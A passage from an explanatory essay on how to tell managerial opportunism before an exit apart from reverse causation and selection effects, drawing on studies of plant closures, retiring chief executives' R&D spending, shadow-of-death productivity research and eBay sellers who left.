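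Neglect can still have worse causes, and a building's disrepair alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Hopland and colleagues cite evidence that Norwegian local governments with short-sighted leaders spent less on maintenance, and Hopland has argued elsewhere that a local government might let its buildings decay on purpose to get a bailout.

### What a faithful manager cuts and keeps

More detailed records can help an observer distinguish the two by comparing outlays that are otherwise alike. In a proper wind-down, cuts depend on how long each outlay takes to pay back. If the chain plans to sell one van and scrap another of the same age, the van for sale should get more attention. A manager who is exploiting the ending chooses cuts by whether anyone will notice. If hidden work with a quick payoff is cut while the shopfronts are kept freshly painted, wind-down is hard to accept as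 the explanation unless the paint helps to sell the shops.

A faithful manager also plans the cuts openly. The manager loses nothing by telling the owners that training has stopped, and they may know a reason to continue it, such as a buyer who wants to keep the technicians. A dated plan is useful evidence because the manager wrote it before anyone knew how the year would turn out. It can also be a cover story, so the observer has to check whether the actual cuts match it.

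The payback rule applies to spending that the business is free to choose. If the chain owes a customer $80, it owes the same $80 with one month left or a hundred. Several kinds of conduct should stay the same for reasons like this:

| Conduct | Why the closing date does not excuse a change |
|---|---|
| Paying refunds, wages and severance that the business owes | The debt comes from a past promise, not from future returns |
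| Honouring warranties, or paying another firm to do so | Customers have already paid for them |
| Brake repairs, gas checks and fire protection | An accident in the last week does as much harm as any other |
| Truthful reports to owners, lenders and customers | They still have decisions to make |
| Keeping records of debts, complaints and safety work | People will need them after the closure |

Some of these payments may still have to wait if the business is insolvent.

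Grussenmeyer, Gencay and Blecker (2014), in *Production Phase-Out During Plant Shutdown*, interviewed managers at eight companies that had shut plants, all German-owned or producing in Germany. The cuts they describe fit the payback rule quite well. A maker of storage equipment reduced its stocks but kept up maintenance, and a maker of construction-site equipment stopped repairing defective items. A company in the electricity industry continued to monitor safety for its workers and neighbours, guaranteed fire protection and set money aside for claims. It was the only one of the eight that monitored its closure. A careful company can therefore protect safety to the end, but the interviews give little reason to think that most do.

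Staff departures make it much harder to tell opportunism from an orderly wind-down. *The cesspool syndrome*, an article on declining organizations, warns that well-qualified employees leave early and that their departure can speed up the decline. Häsänen's thesis on a plant closure, *Organizational death and employee motivation*, supports anecdotal reports that high performers stop performing, although low performers who felt unfairly treated tried harder. If the only person who processes refunds finds another job, refunds will be late even if the manager is honest. Gas checks could be late for the same reason.

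A faithful manager can expect staff to leave before the closing date and plan for it. The chain can pay key staff to stay, and it can stop accepting gas jobs when its last qualified technician leaves. Problems caused by staff losses should start when people leave, and they should hurt the chain as well as its customers. If the bookkeeper leaves, for example, some invoices will not be sent. The most reliable check is what the manager reports to the owners. A late refund alone proves little, since short staffing could cause it. But even a manager with almost no staff can tell the owners that refunds are six weeks late, so reporting an unpaid refund as paid is strong evidence of opportunism.

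### Whose time is running out

The payback rule depends on how long the business will last, not how long its manager will stay. A closing firm has little time to earn back what it spends. But when a chief executive retires, the firm usually carries on, and money she spent before leaving can earn returns for years.

Suppose the executive retires in six months, and the technician's course would cost $6,000 and bring in $500 a month for five years. The course would earn $30,000, so the shareholders would gain $24,000. But if her bonus depends on profits up to her retirement, she counts only $3,000 of the returns and sees a $3,000 loss. A faithful manager would book the course whoever runs the firm next year. The wind-down part of the horizon effect is then zero, so we can learn more about opportunism from studies of executives with shortened horizons than from studies of closing firms. An AI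 system that will be replaced next month in a continuing business is in the executive's position, unlike the AI manager of the repair chain, which is closing too.

An executive's retirement justifies some delay. The successor may want a different strategy, so the outgoing executive might leave them the decision on a large, irreversible project. That explains a pause of a few months on certain projects, with the board's knowledge, but not a general fall in investment over several years.

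In principle, shares could solve the executive's problem the way resale value solves it for vans. If the share price reflected everything the firm's investments will earn, a retiring executive about to sell her shares would invest as usual until her last day. This works only if investors know what the investments are worth.

### Why shareholders might want less research

Researchers since Dechow and Sloan (1991) have reported that firms spend less on research and development (R&D) as their chief executives approach retirement. The usual interpretation is that the executives neglect the firm's future because they won't be there for it. Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, doubt this interpretation, partly because shareholders can see R&D spending in the accounts and reward it directly. They built a model in which the shareholders themselves want the cut.

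In the model, a firm starts a new project each period, and every project takes two periods. An executive serves for one period and decides how much to invest. Towards the end of the period, she can privately learn how promising the project is. She cannot lie about what she learns, but she can withhold it. Investors then set the share price, she sells her shares and retires, and her successor decides how much effort to put into the project, knowing only what she disclosed.

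The executive reveals good news and hides bad news. Investors can't tell whether her silence means she is hiding something or doesn't know, so they price it as a mixture of the two. Suppose the project's prospects are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and investors think there is an even chance that she knows them. In the model, she then announces anything above about 41 and hides anything below it, and investors treat silence as 41. If the true figure is 10, the new shareholders have paid too much and her successor works on a drug with poor prospects as though it had a fair chance.

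A retiring executive is more tempted to withhold bad news about a larger project, because the same news moves the share price further when more money is at stake. Shareholders who cannot make her disclose it can at least keep the project small. Ramanan and Gong prove that the value-maximizing level of R&D is then lower than a long-serving executive would choose. This holds even if the retiring executive owns the whole firm, so shirking at the owners' expense cannot be the reason. If a rule forces her to disclose everything, or bans disclosure, the best level of R&D returns to normal.

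Another remedy is to make the executive keep all her shares until the results are known. In the model, this restores normal investment, but executives want some of their money sooner, and letting her sell any of her shares early brings back part of the problem.

A proof that shareholders could want the cut does not show that they usually do. The paper's main example is Eli Lilly, a drug company whose R&D spending fell from 20.75 per cent of revenue in 2005 to 18.76 per cent in 2007. The company released good news about its future drugs in late 2007, its chief executive retired shortly afterwards, and the ratio rose to 21.13 per cent under his successor. These events fit the paper's argument, but the ratio also falls when sales grow quickly, and one example is not enough to establish the cause.

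The news itself would be a better test. If the theory is right, retiring executives should announce more good news and less bad news than others, and should keep failing projects alive longer. Ramanan and Gong cite Xu and Yan's (2011) finding that later patents refer less often to patents filed in an executive's final year. That is consistent with prolonging weak projects, but also with loss of interest.

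The model shows how the earlier formula for opportunism can mislead. An executive who cuts R&D because her shareholders want her to breaches no duty by cutting. The formula would still count the whole cut as opportunism, because a faithful manager would disclose everything and her shareholders would then not need the cut. Any opportunism lies in what the executive does not disclose, which the spending figures do not record.

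### Factories that did better after the announcement

Workers in a closing factory will lose their jobs however well they perform, so the last-period argument implies that they should work less hard. Magnus Hansson of Örebro University studied closures at ten manufacturing companies, eight of them in Sweden, between 2002 and 2007. According to the Swedish Research Council's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (2008), productivity in every case fell when the workers heard the news and were angry and worried, then rose once negotiations were over and everyone knew the terms. In his dissertation, *On closedowns*, Hansson tested four closures statistically and found a significant rise in three.

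Hansson's explanation is that managers become busy with other matters, which leaves workers free to reorganize their own jobs. He adds that a firm closure date removes uncertainty, whereas ordinary job cuts leave people wondering who will be next. In *Workers' Last Performance*, Bergman and Wigblad (1999) had already examined four factories under an open or unspoken threat of closure. They too credited the workers' initiative and rejected the idea that managers had frightened people into working harder.

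Managers' withdrawal cannot be the whole explanation. In *Goal setting and plant closure*, Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson (2011) studied a closure in which management kept its targets demanding for all 29 months. They surveyed employees in February 2006 and again a year later, with a sample of 151, and concluded that the targets had worked. They suggest that people gradually accept the end and adopt new career goals, so finishing the closure becomes a step towards the next job. Some workers may also hope that good results will save the plant or earn them a reference.

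Output per worker may also rise because the factory has cut back on maintenance and training. Suppose it employs 100 people. Ninety of them make 10 items a day each, and the other ten maintain the machines and train staff. Output is 900 items a day, or 9 per employee. After the closure is announced, eight of the ten move to the production line. Output rises to 980, or 9.8 per employee, an increase of about 9 per cent with nobody working harder. The machines will eventually deteriorate, but not until after the factory has closed. Shutting the least productive line first would also raise output per employee.

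Skipped maintenance probably does not explain all of the rise in productivity. Grussenmeyer and colleagues, describing earlier research on these closures, report better quality as well as higher productivity, and neglecting machines would not usually improve quality. Hansson also observed and interviewed people at three of the companies, where workers without formal authority had taken on more responsibility. To estimate how much each factor contributed, a researcher would need data on maintenance hours and breakdowns as well as output. The comparison should also start before the announcement, because a rise from the low point just after it may only be a recovery.

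These studies are good evidence that a short horizon does not automatically make people careless. But they cover only a few factories, mostly in Sweden, where workers have strong legal protection, and they measure workers' output more than managers' honesty.

### Best for the owner and best for everyone

A faithful manager's decision can still fall short of what would be best for everyone. With six months left, the technician's course costs the repair chain $6,000 and brings in only $3,000. But if she takes the skill to her next employer and earns an extra $300 a month for two years, she gains $7,200. The course is then worth $10,200 in total, so cancelling it is a loss overall even though it saves the owners money. A good manager might offer to split the cost. If the technician paid $3,000, the owners would break even and she would be $4,200 better off.

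Owners sometimes gain by destroying something useful. Grussenmeyer and colleagues interviewed a company in the paper industry that disposed of all the machines from its closed plant so that no competitor could buy them and add capacity. That may have been best for its owners, but it was probably worse for paper buyers. Unless competition law forbids it, a manager who does this breaches no duty to the buyers and is not an opportunist in the sense used here.

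Rydell and Wigblad's *The Quest for CSR in Closedowns* reports that long notice of a closure helps workers find new jobs, often before the old ones end. It also cites a Swedish study in which laid-off men faced a higher risk of death. For the employer, notice carries a risk of sabotage and early resignations, although the rise in productivity that follows notice can offset some of that. At the time of the paper, the law required four to six months' notice in Sweden and two months in the United States. A tobacco company in Kentucky gave its workers three years' notice, although its agreement with them required only eighteen months.

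A manager who gives only the legal minimum notice may cause much avoidable hardship. An observer should record that harm separately from opportunism, because the remedy is a longer notice period in the law or the labour contract. Watching the manager more closely would not help workers who were never entitled to more notice.

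## When decline causes the exit

The payback rule describes what a faithful manager would do given a closing date. In many businesses, however, the decline comes first and leads the owners to set the date. This reverse causation produces a pre-exit decline even if nobody thinks about the end until it arrives. The decline can also look like a sudden loss of effort because of the way researchers arrange exit data.

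### A decline made by coin tosses

Researchers often line up their records by time before exit, so that every firm's last month falls in the same column, however long the firm lasted. This alignment alone creates a decline.

Suppose a firm's performance starts at 2. Each month a fair coin moves it up or down by 1, and the firm closes if it reaches 0. Only two sequences of tosses close a firm after exactly four months:

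| Performance | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First closing firm | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second closing firm | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of firms still open after month 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

On average, the closing firms held steady for two months and then fell sharply. Nobody's behaviour changed, and the coin was fair throughout. The average falls because the observer chose these firms after seeing where they ended up, and a firm that closes in month 4 must have stood at 1 the month before. An observer who overlooks this selection might think that the managers stopped trying in month 3.

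Comparing the closing firms with the survivors makes the illusion worse. The survivors seem to improve because the unlucky firms have dropped out, and the gap between the two groups widens every month. Yet average performance across all sixteen possible sequences of four tosses is 2 in every month if a closed firm is counted as 0.

The decline can also last longer. Firms that close after six months average 2, 2.2, 2.4, 2.2, 2, 1 and 0, so their average starts falling four months before they close.

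An observer can avoid the illusion by working forwards from all the firms that stand at 1 in a given month, before anyone knows which will close. With a fair coin, half of them close the next month. If managers gave up when they saw that closure was near, more than half would close.

Economists use more realistic versions of this model. *The Shadow of Death* (Kiyota and Takizawa, 2006) describes one by Hugo Hopenhayn, in which a firm's productivity changes at random from year to year, but a good year makes another good year more likely. The firm closes when its profits fall below a certain level. Most firms decline gradually to that level, so the model predicts a decline before closure even when managers do their best every year.

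### Ashenfelter's dip

The best-known example of this problem is the fall in earnings before job training, which economists call Ashenfelter's dip. Suppose workers earn $600 a week in a good year and $400 in a bad one, with even chances each year. A course runs once, and only workers who have just had a bad year sign up. Their weekly pay averages $500 in the year before the bad one, $400 in the bad year and $500 in the year after, even if the course teaches them nothing. A before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the course's effect by $100.

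The workers' bad luck is temporary, whereas a coin-toss firm that falls to 1 is as likely to fall again as to recover. Real firms probably have both kinds of bad luck. When a firm closes after a temporary setback, nobody sees the recovery it would have had. If only the chief executive leaves, the recovery can be visible. If the board dismissed her after an unlucky year, profits will tend to rise under almost any successor, which makes her look worse than she was.

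### The shadow of death

*Productivity and Firm Turnover in Israeli Industry* (Griliches and Regev, 1992) found that firms that later closed were already less productive several years before closing, and called this the "shadow of death". Kiyota and Takizawa looked for it in Japan, and *The shadow of death* (Carreira and Teixeira, 2009) looked for it in Portugal. *Lingering illness or sudden death?* (Fackler, Schnabel and Wagner, 2012) studied the number of employees at German workplaces, and *Misallocation under the Shadow of Death* (Miyakawa, Oikawa and Ueda, 2022) studied the sales of Japanese firms that closed voluntarily.

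| Study | Country and years | Which exits | Size of the decline or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griliches and Regev | Israel, 1979–1988 | Industrial firms | Lower productivity several years before exit |
| Kiyota and Takizawa | Japan, 1995–2002 | Firms with at least 50 workers that left a government survey | Lower productivity predicts exit up to five years ahead |
| Carreira and Teixeira | Portugal, 1991–2000 | 293 closures among about 1,900 manufacturers | Productivity 16 per cent below survivors' a year before exit |
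| Fackler and colleagues | West Germany, 1980–2003 | 62,674 workplaces that had at least ten employees five years earlier | Staff numbers fell by 4, 5, 8, 13 and 40 per cent in the last five years |
| Miyakawa and colleagues | Japan, 2008–2019 | Voluntary closures, roughly 9,000 a year | Sales 42 per cent of a typical firm's sixteen years before exit, and 20 per cent one year before |

Together these studies make it hard to believe that most closures come without warning. They are less clear about how much of the productivity gap between closing and surviving firms comes from decline. The Portuguese firms that closed in 2000 were 15.5 per cent less productive than survivors in 1991, 25.7 per cent less in 1992 and 23.7 per cent less in 1999. The gap was no larger in 1999 than in 1992, so most of it was a long-standing difference between the two groups.

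The German figures describe a real decline. A workplace that shrank at the average rates would go from 100 employees to about 74 in four years, and then to about 49 in the fifth. (Fackler and colleagues divide each change by the average of the two years' staff, so their 40 per cent fall is about 34 per cent of the earlier year's staff.) The results hardly changed when they matched each closing workplace with a surviving one of similar size and workforce in the same industry and year. However, they counted a workplace as a survivor only if it stayed open for at least five more years. They reasonably wanted to avoid comparing closures with other workplaces already in serious trouble, but choosing firms by their later success also adds some of the illusion shown in the coin-toss table.

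Closing firms decline on average, but not every one declines steadily. Only 17 per cent of the closing workplaces in West Germany went five years without adding staff in any year, compared with 6 per cent of survivors. In Portugal, 22 per cent of the firms that closed between 1998 and 2000 had been in the most productive fifth in 1997, while 34 per cent had been in the least productive fifth. Weak firms often survived, too, with 92 per cent of the least productive fifth in 1991 still open three years later. Carreira and Teixeira point out that an owner's decision to close can depend on other ways of earning a living as well as on the firm's performance. They could not separate bankruptcies from voluntary closures, so a few of the productive firms they counted as failures may have closed because their owners retired.

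Some datasets count a firm as an exit when it has only shrunk. The survey that Kiyota and Takizawa used covers only firms with 50 or more workers, so a firm that shrinks from 55 workers to 45 counts as an exit, although it may trade for another twenty years. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with firms that had at least 51 workers, but moving the limit by one worker is a weak test. They measured performance more carefully, using productivity instead of profits because unlisted Japanese firms have a tax reason to understate their profits. By their estimate, a firm 10 per cent more productive than average had a 47 per cent chance of lasting seven years, compared with 42 per cent for the average firm.

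Changes in staff could cause decline as well as result from it. Fackler and colleagues cite studies of Austria and Maryland in which the more skilled workers left first, but they found the opposite in West Germany. The share of low-qualified employees fell by 1.7 percentage points in closing workplaces during their last year, compared with 0.4 points in survivors. They suggest that managers dismissed the least productive workers first to try to save the business. If so, many of these managers were still trying to keep the firm open in its last year.

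### Weak firms that stop investing

A firm may also stop investing because it is weak, long before anyone has set a closing date. Suppose a research team costs $50,000 a year and adds 10 per cent to that year's profit. A firm that earns $2 million should keep the team, because it gains $200,000, but a firm that earns $200,000 should disband it, because it gains only $20,000.

Miyakawa and colleagues build a model of a whole economy on this idea. Research has a fixed cost, and success raises a firm's productivity by a percentage, so research is worth more to a large firm than to a small one. Once a firm's sales fall below a certain level, its best choice is to stop research. Its competitors keep improving, so it loses market share until its sales reach a second, lower level and it closes. The period between the two levels is the "shadow of death". An observer looking back would see research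 stop, then sales fall, then the firm close. A manager who was milking the business before leaving could produce the same sequence.

Their data only partly fit the model. Firms that stopped research had much lower sales than those that continued, and the gap widened afterwards. But the gap did not clearly widen in the five years before they stopped, which it should have done if recent decline had made them stop. The researchers say that firms still doing research are a mixture of successes and failures, which could hide the trend. The results are better evidence that small firms give up research than that shrinking firms do.

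Many owners of small Japanese businesses are old and might let the business run down as they approach retirement, which would be a horizon effect rather than reverse causation. Miyakawa and colleagues repeated the analysis for firms that had survived at least ten years and whose owners were no older than 65, and still found the decline. Old age therefore doesn't fully explain it, though an owner of 60 can also be planning to retire.

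How long the decline lasts depends partly on conditions outside the firm. In industries that received larger subsidies, firms had smaller sales relative to others when they closed, which suggests that subsidies had kept them going. A better second-hand market for equipment should make firms close sooner, because the owners can sell it for more, but the evidence was mixed. A ten-year decline in a subsidized industry may mean only that the owners could afford to keep the firm open.

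### What an early decline can rule out

The shadow-of-death studies count against the idea that pre-exit decline is mostly last-minute cheating. A manager can exploit an ending only if he or she at least suspects it is coming. If a firm was already declining nine years before it closed, the manager's plans for the last month are a poor explanation for the first eight years. An early decline also suggests a different cause, such as a stronger competitor, that could have kept hurting the firm until it closed.

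A slow decline does not rule out cheating in a particular firm. The manager may have committed fraud in the final year, and yearly figures for sales or staff would probably not reveal it. An owner who intends to retire in ten years can also start neglecting the business today.

Decline can itself tempt a firm to cheat, because a weak firm has less future business to lose. For Rasmusen's seller, good work costs 100 and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the seller can charge 150, honest work earns 50 a year and cheating earns 150 once. Cheating is worth 136 today, since the money arrives at the end of the year. If the firm has a chance q of closing at the end of each year, honest work is worth 50/(0.1 + q). That is 500 with no risk of closure and 167 at a risk of 20 per cent, so the seller stays honest in both cases. At 30 per cent it is 125, and the seller does better by cheating.

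A firm in slow decline could start to cheat years before it sets a closing date. Its bad work would also drive customers away and bring the closure nearer. In such a firm, reverse causation and opportunism are parts of the same process, and we cannot determine how much harm the cheating did by establishing which came first.

### Sellers who left eBay

eBay sellers offer a closer view, because buyers rate individual sales. In a 2006 version of their study, Cabral and Hortacsu followed 819 sellers of four products: a gold coin, a set of silver coins, an IBM laptop and a Beanie Baby teddy bear. They collected the data between October 2002 and March 2003, including each seller's whole history of ratings. The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative. The researchers counted neutral ratings as bad ones, because users of the site seemed to read them that way.

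They checked again in the first week of January 2004. They counted a seller as having left if the account had made no transactions for 45 days, a period that included the Christmas rush, or if eBay no longer recognized the account. By this definition, 256 sellers had left, almost a third. Some may only have been taking a break or trading under a new name.

Sellers with fewer positive ratings were more likely to leave. Bad ratings made up 4.38 per cent of the last 25 ratings for leavers' sales, compared with 1.61 per cent over their whole careers. Cabral and Hortacsu left out accounts that eBay no longer recognized because their ratings were not visible. If eBay closed some of these accounts for fraud, the figures exclude some of the worst cheats.

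The rise is large in percentage terms, but it amounts to about 0.7 extra bad ratings per seller. The coin-toss problem could produce a rise of that size. Suppose every sale has the same 1.61 per cent chance of a bad rating throughout a seller's career, and some sellers quit straight after getting one. Their last 25 ratings then include that bad rating plus, on average, about 0.4 more among the other 24, which makes 5.5 per cent bad. If seven in ten leavers quit this way and the rest left at random, the average across all leavers would be about 4.4 per cent, even though nobody's service had got worse.

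Chance cannot explain every case. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received bad ratings on 11 of her last 25 sales, or 44 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent over her whole history, so something in her business must have changed. A similar collapse in one leaver in sixteen, with no change in the others, would also account for the whole average rise. The rise could therefore come from a few exits like hers, many discouraged sellers, or a mixture.

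Cabral and Hortacsu call an exit "opportunistic" if the share of bad ratings in a seller's last 25 sales is more than twice their lifetime share. This definition does not take motive into account. A seller with a lifetime share of 1 per cent meets it with a single bad rating in those 25 sales, which one lost parcel could cause.

They admit that their data fit two explanations. In one, sellers build a good reputation, plan to leave and cheat their last customers. In the other, something outside the seller's control makes the service worse, bad ratings follow, and the seller gives up. They give the example of a seller who lives near a parcel depot and then has to move farther away. They say anecdotes point to deliberate cheating in many cases, but telling the two apart would take more research.

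Other results in the study support parts of each explanation. After a seller's first bad rating, weekly sales growth dropped from about 7 per cent to about minus 7 per cent. Worse service might have caused both the rating and the drop, so the researchers looked at 41 sellers whose first bad rating was evidently a mistake, with a comment such as "Good transaction." Their growth fell even more, from 14 per cent to minus 12 per cent. A mistaken rating cannot reflect worse service, so bad ratings seem to damage a business by themselves, as reverse causation requires.

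The second bad rating also came sooner than the first. Laptop sellers made 93 sales before the first bad rating and only about 59 more before the second. Cabral and Hortacsu tested whether buyers had become harsher. Sellers were no more likely to retaliate against the first complaint than against later ones, so fear of retaliation had not held the first complainers back. The first complainers were also no more critical of other sellers than later complainers. A student who compared pairs of comments judged the second one nastier only 51 per cent of the time. Cabral and Hortacsu concluded that the sellers had changed. Their preferred explanation is that a seller who has lost a perfect record has less reason to make an effort.

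A seller who had moved away from the depot would also get bad ratings more often. Cabral and Hortacsu object that such misfortunes should sometimes reverse, and they never saw the rate of bad ratings fall again. Their objection is reasonable for temporary setbacks, but a permanent move or a chronic illness would not reverse.

The reasons for the last complaints could help to tell the explanations apart. The researchers sorted first and second bad ratings by reason, and found that 10 per cent of the first and 13 per cent of the second were for goods that never arrived. Sorting the ratings just before exit the same way would show whether buyers were mostly complaining about slow parcels or missing ones. The number of items on offer could also help, because a seller planning to run off with buyers' money has a reason to list as much as possible in the last weeks, while a discouraged seller would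 probably list less. Neither sign is proof, because an honest seller whose supplier goes bankrupt after a busy month will also leave many buyers with nothing.

### Chief executives in their last years

In *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) studied R&D, advertising, capital spending and accruals before and after changes of chief executive between 1971 and 1989 at companies in the *Forbes* pay surveys. Accruals are accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash, such as income from a sale that the customer has not yet paid for. Executives have some freedom over all four.

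A firm in trouble would show many of the changes that critics blamed on opportunistic executives. It has less money for research and advertising, it has to write down stock that it cannot sell, and its board is more likely to replace the chief executive. Critics suspected departing executives of cutting long-term spending to raise their last profits, and of using accruals to hide bad results. They suspected new executives of taking a "big bath", writing off as many losses as possible at the start and blaming the predecessor. Because decline could produce many of the same changes, Murphy and Zimmerman analysed the four items jointly with the firm's performance, and asked how much of the change around a departure could be attributed to the executives once performance was accounted for.

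Suppose a firm's R&D falls from $50 million to $42 million around the time its chief executive leaves. Other firms that had the same fall in sales but kept their chief executives cut R&D from $50 million to $44 million. Poor performance then explains $6 million of the cut, and only the remaining $2 million could be the executive's own choice.

Murphy and Zimmerman concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes in all four items. The timing supported this conclusion, because R&D fell during the successor's first four years, not in the departing executive's last full year or the year she left. Advertising and capital spending did not fall in her last full year either. She could not have made the later cuts herself, but she could still have caused them, for example by keeping weak projects alive until she retired, as Ramanan and Gong's model predicts.

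This timing conflicts with Dechow and Sloan's finding that R&D falls before retirement in research-intensive industries. They found no sign that the cuts went with poor performance, the explanation Murphy and Zimmerman favoured. The cuts were also smaller where the executive owned more shares, which fits a horizon effect, since shares give an executive a stake in the firm's future. But share ownership is not random, and executives with large holdings may be founders whose firms are doing well and have less need to cut anything.

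The choice of firms may explain part of the disagreement. Executives in research-heavy industries have large R&D budgets to cut, whereas a broad sample of big companies includes many that do little research, where even a determined opportunist would barely change the average. The method also matters, because controlling for performance removes some of the effect of opportunism if the executive's own misconduct caused the poor performance. If she neglects customers in her last two years and sales fall, the analysis will treat the resulting R&D cut as a normal response to lower sales.

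Murphy and Zimmerman did not rule out discretion in firms that had performed badly before the executive left. Discretion is most to be expected in these firms, because an executive who thinks the board is about to dismiss her has a short horizon and something to hide, and her successor can blame losses on her. But these are also the firms where trouble in the business would have changed the figures anyway. Healthy firms with a planned retirement are much easier to study, but opportunism may be less likely there.

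### Using dates to tell the explanations apart

The most useful date is when the decision-maker first expected the exit, which can be long before anyone else hears of it. Suppose the repair chain's owners announce the closure in January, and complaints started to rise the previous June. If the manager learned in May that the owners were planning to close, the decline came after the news, even though it began seven months before the announcement. Letters to the landlord or a broker's valuation of the business can help an observer date the plan, but a seller who privately decides to disappear with customers' money may leave no such records.

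A sudden drop at the announcement suggests that the news mattered, but it doesn't prove a horizon effect or show whose behaviour changed. Customers may go elsewhere when they hear that the chain is closing, and technicians may resign. In the earlier model, even a faithful manager would halve spending on upkeep that day. Monthly figures can help if they separate the manager's decisions from other people's responses.

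The order of events inside the business gives another clue. If sales fell in March and the manager cut training in June, the fall in sales may well have caused the cut, whereas a cut that came first looks more like a cause of the decline. This test fails when managers see trouble coming. A manager who knows in January that the chain's largest customer will leave in March may sensibly cancel courses in February, and the records will then show the cut before the loss of sales that prompted it.

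Cancelled closures also provide evidence. If care falls after owners announce a closure and recovers soon after they cancel it, the expectation of closing probably caused at least part of the fall. But owners tend to cancel closures of businesses that are already recovering, which would produce the same pattern even if the expectation of closing had no effect.

A stronger approach is to work forwards, as with the coin-toss firms, by starting with businesses that have similar sales, debts and recent trends at one date. Those whose managers expect to close can then be compared with those whose managers expect to continue. This removes the part of the decline that comes from choosing firms by how they ended. The comparison still fails if the managers who expect to close know something that isn't in the records, such as a lawsuit that is about to ruin the firm, because their businesses would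 have done worse whatever they expected. It avoids this problem only when the closure has nothing to do with the firm's prospects.

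## When the worse performers are the ones who leave

Closing businesses can perform worse than surviving ones long before any decline, as was mostly the case among the Portuguese manufacturers. Selection, unlike reverse causation, can therefore make leavers look bad even if none of them got worse.

### A hundred sellers who never changed

Suppose 100 sellers trade on a website. Twenty are careless, and 10 per cent of their sales lead to a complaint. The other eighty are careful, and 2 per cent of their sales lead to one. Over a year, half of the careless sellers leave, perhaps because they earn less, and 5 per cent of the careful ones leave too.

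| Group | Careless sellers | Careful sellers | Average complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 20 | 80 | 3.6% |
| Leavers | 10 | 4 | 7.7% |
| Stayers | 10 | 76 | 2.9% |

Every seller treated customers the same way throughout, but the leavers' rate is more than twice the rate for the whole group. Someone who saw only these averages might think that sellers cheat when they are about to leave. The average for those still trading also fell from 3.6 to 2.9 per cent, so the website's owners could wrongly conclude that sellers had improved their service.

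Selection can even look like a sudden decline. Suppose the ten careless leavers each traded for one year and the four careful ones for three years, and the records are lined up by time before exit. Two years before exit, only the careful sellers were trading, so the average complaint rate is 2 per cent. In the last year the average also includes the careless sellers and rises to 7.7 per cent, so complaints appear to have almost quadrupled as the exit approached.

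Comparing each seller with its own past removes both illusions. If a careless seller's rate stays at 10 per cent and a careful seller's stays at 2 per cent, the average change is zero. Statisticians do this in large datasets by giving every seller its own baseline, a method called fixed effects. Cabral and Hortacsu's eBay study also compared leavers' last ratings with their own career records, so a lasting difference between careless and careful sellers cannot explain the rise they found.

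The remedy requires an earlier period to compare with. If someone opens an account, cheats every buyer for a month and vanishes, the comparison shows no change because there was never an honest period.

### Where a seller's own past misleads

Comparing a seller with its own past assumes that it would otherwise have carried on as before, which is wrong if the sellers who leave were already on a different trend. Suppose a seller's complaint rate over four years was 6, 7, 8 and 9 per cent because its packing machine was wearing out. The last year is 2 points worse than the average of the previous three, but it is exactly what the trend predicts. Subtracting the trend therefore leaves no horizon effect, which is correct if the machine caused the rise. But if the owner decided four years ago to retire and has neglected the business a little more each year, the trend is itself the horizon effect,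 and subtracting it removes what the observer is trying to measure.

People also choose exit dates to suit misconduct they have already planned. A seller who intends to take payment for fifty laptops, send none and disappear will have a clean record until a terrible last week. The comparison correctly shows that this seller got worse, and the conduct is plainly opportunism. However, the plan to steal came first and made the exit necessary, so the approaching end did not tempt an honest seller to steal. This difference matters when predicting what other sellers would do. If three sellers in a hundred steal and run, and nobody else leaves, every exit in the data involves theft, but the website's owners would be wrong to expect all hundred to steal if they announced a closing date.

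Getting caught produces a similar record for people who never expected to leave. Suppose a bookkeeper works honestly for five years, then starts stealing $1,000 a month in March, expecting to continue for years. An auditor notices at the end of May, and her employer dismisses her that day. Her record shows theft only in the three months before her exit, even though she didn't expect to leave when she stole. If the auditor had taken two years to notice, the bookkeeper's last three months would have looked no worse than the three before them.

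An observer should separate dismissals from resignations and planned retirements. Deleting the dismissals would create a new bias by removing the people who cheated because they were about to leave and got caught.

### Older executives and research spending

In *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, Cazier (2011) reviewed earlier studies of whether chief executives cut R&D as they approach retirement, and found that the answer depended on the method. Most of the evidence for cuts came from comparisons across firms, in which firms with older or longer-serving executives spent less on R&D. Cazier identified two factors that distort such comparisons in a broad sample of executives from the S&P 1500, an index of American companies. When he followed the same executives over time, he found no evidence of cuts.

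*The CEO career horizon problem* (Lammertink, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on this work, attributes the distortions to survivorship and to how firms choose their executives. Firms that do a lot of research tend to hire executives with longer careers ahead of them. Suppose a biotechnology firm spends 15 per cent of its revenue on research and always appoints executives in their forties, while a biscuit maker spends 1 per cent and appoints them in their late fifties. Older executives would then be associated with lower research spending, even though neither firm's spending ever changes.

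Suppose ten executives aged 50 run similar firms. Five spend $60 million a year on research and five spend $20 million, so the average is $40 million. Expensive research sometimes fails, and by the age of 64 four of the big spenders have lost their jobs, along with one of the small spenders. The five who remain spend $28 million on average. Survivorship makes it look as if executives cut research by $12 million as they neared retirement, though none of them did.

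Lammertink studied 290 large American firms between 2010 and 2020, measuring an executive's horizon as 70 minus his or her age. After adjusting for industry, Lammertink found no overall link between horizon and R&D spending across firms. Spending was lower, however, where executives had both a short horizon and large shareholdings, as one would expect if executives avoid risk to protect their wealth. That link disappeared when Lammertink compared each firm only with itself. Within each executive's term, R&D spending rose as the horizon got shorter.

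The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lammertink's equations do not adjust for the year. Executives get a year older every calendar year, so anything that pushed up R&D spending in the 2010s, such as inflation or the long economic upturn, would look like an effect of ageing. A better test is whether R&D spending grew more slowly in an executive's last years than in the same years at similar firms whose executives were staying. The age measure is also crude, since it gives a 45-year-old a shorter horizon than a 40-year-old when neither is close to leaving. Lammertink suggests looking at executives aged 62 to 65 instead.

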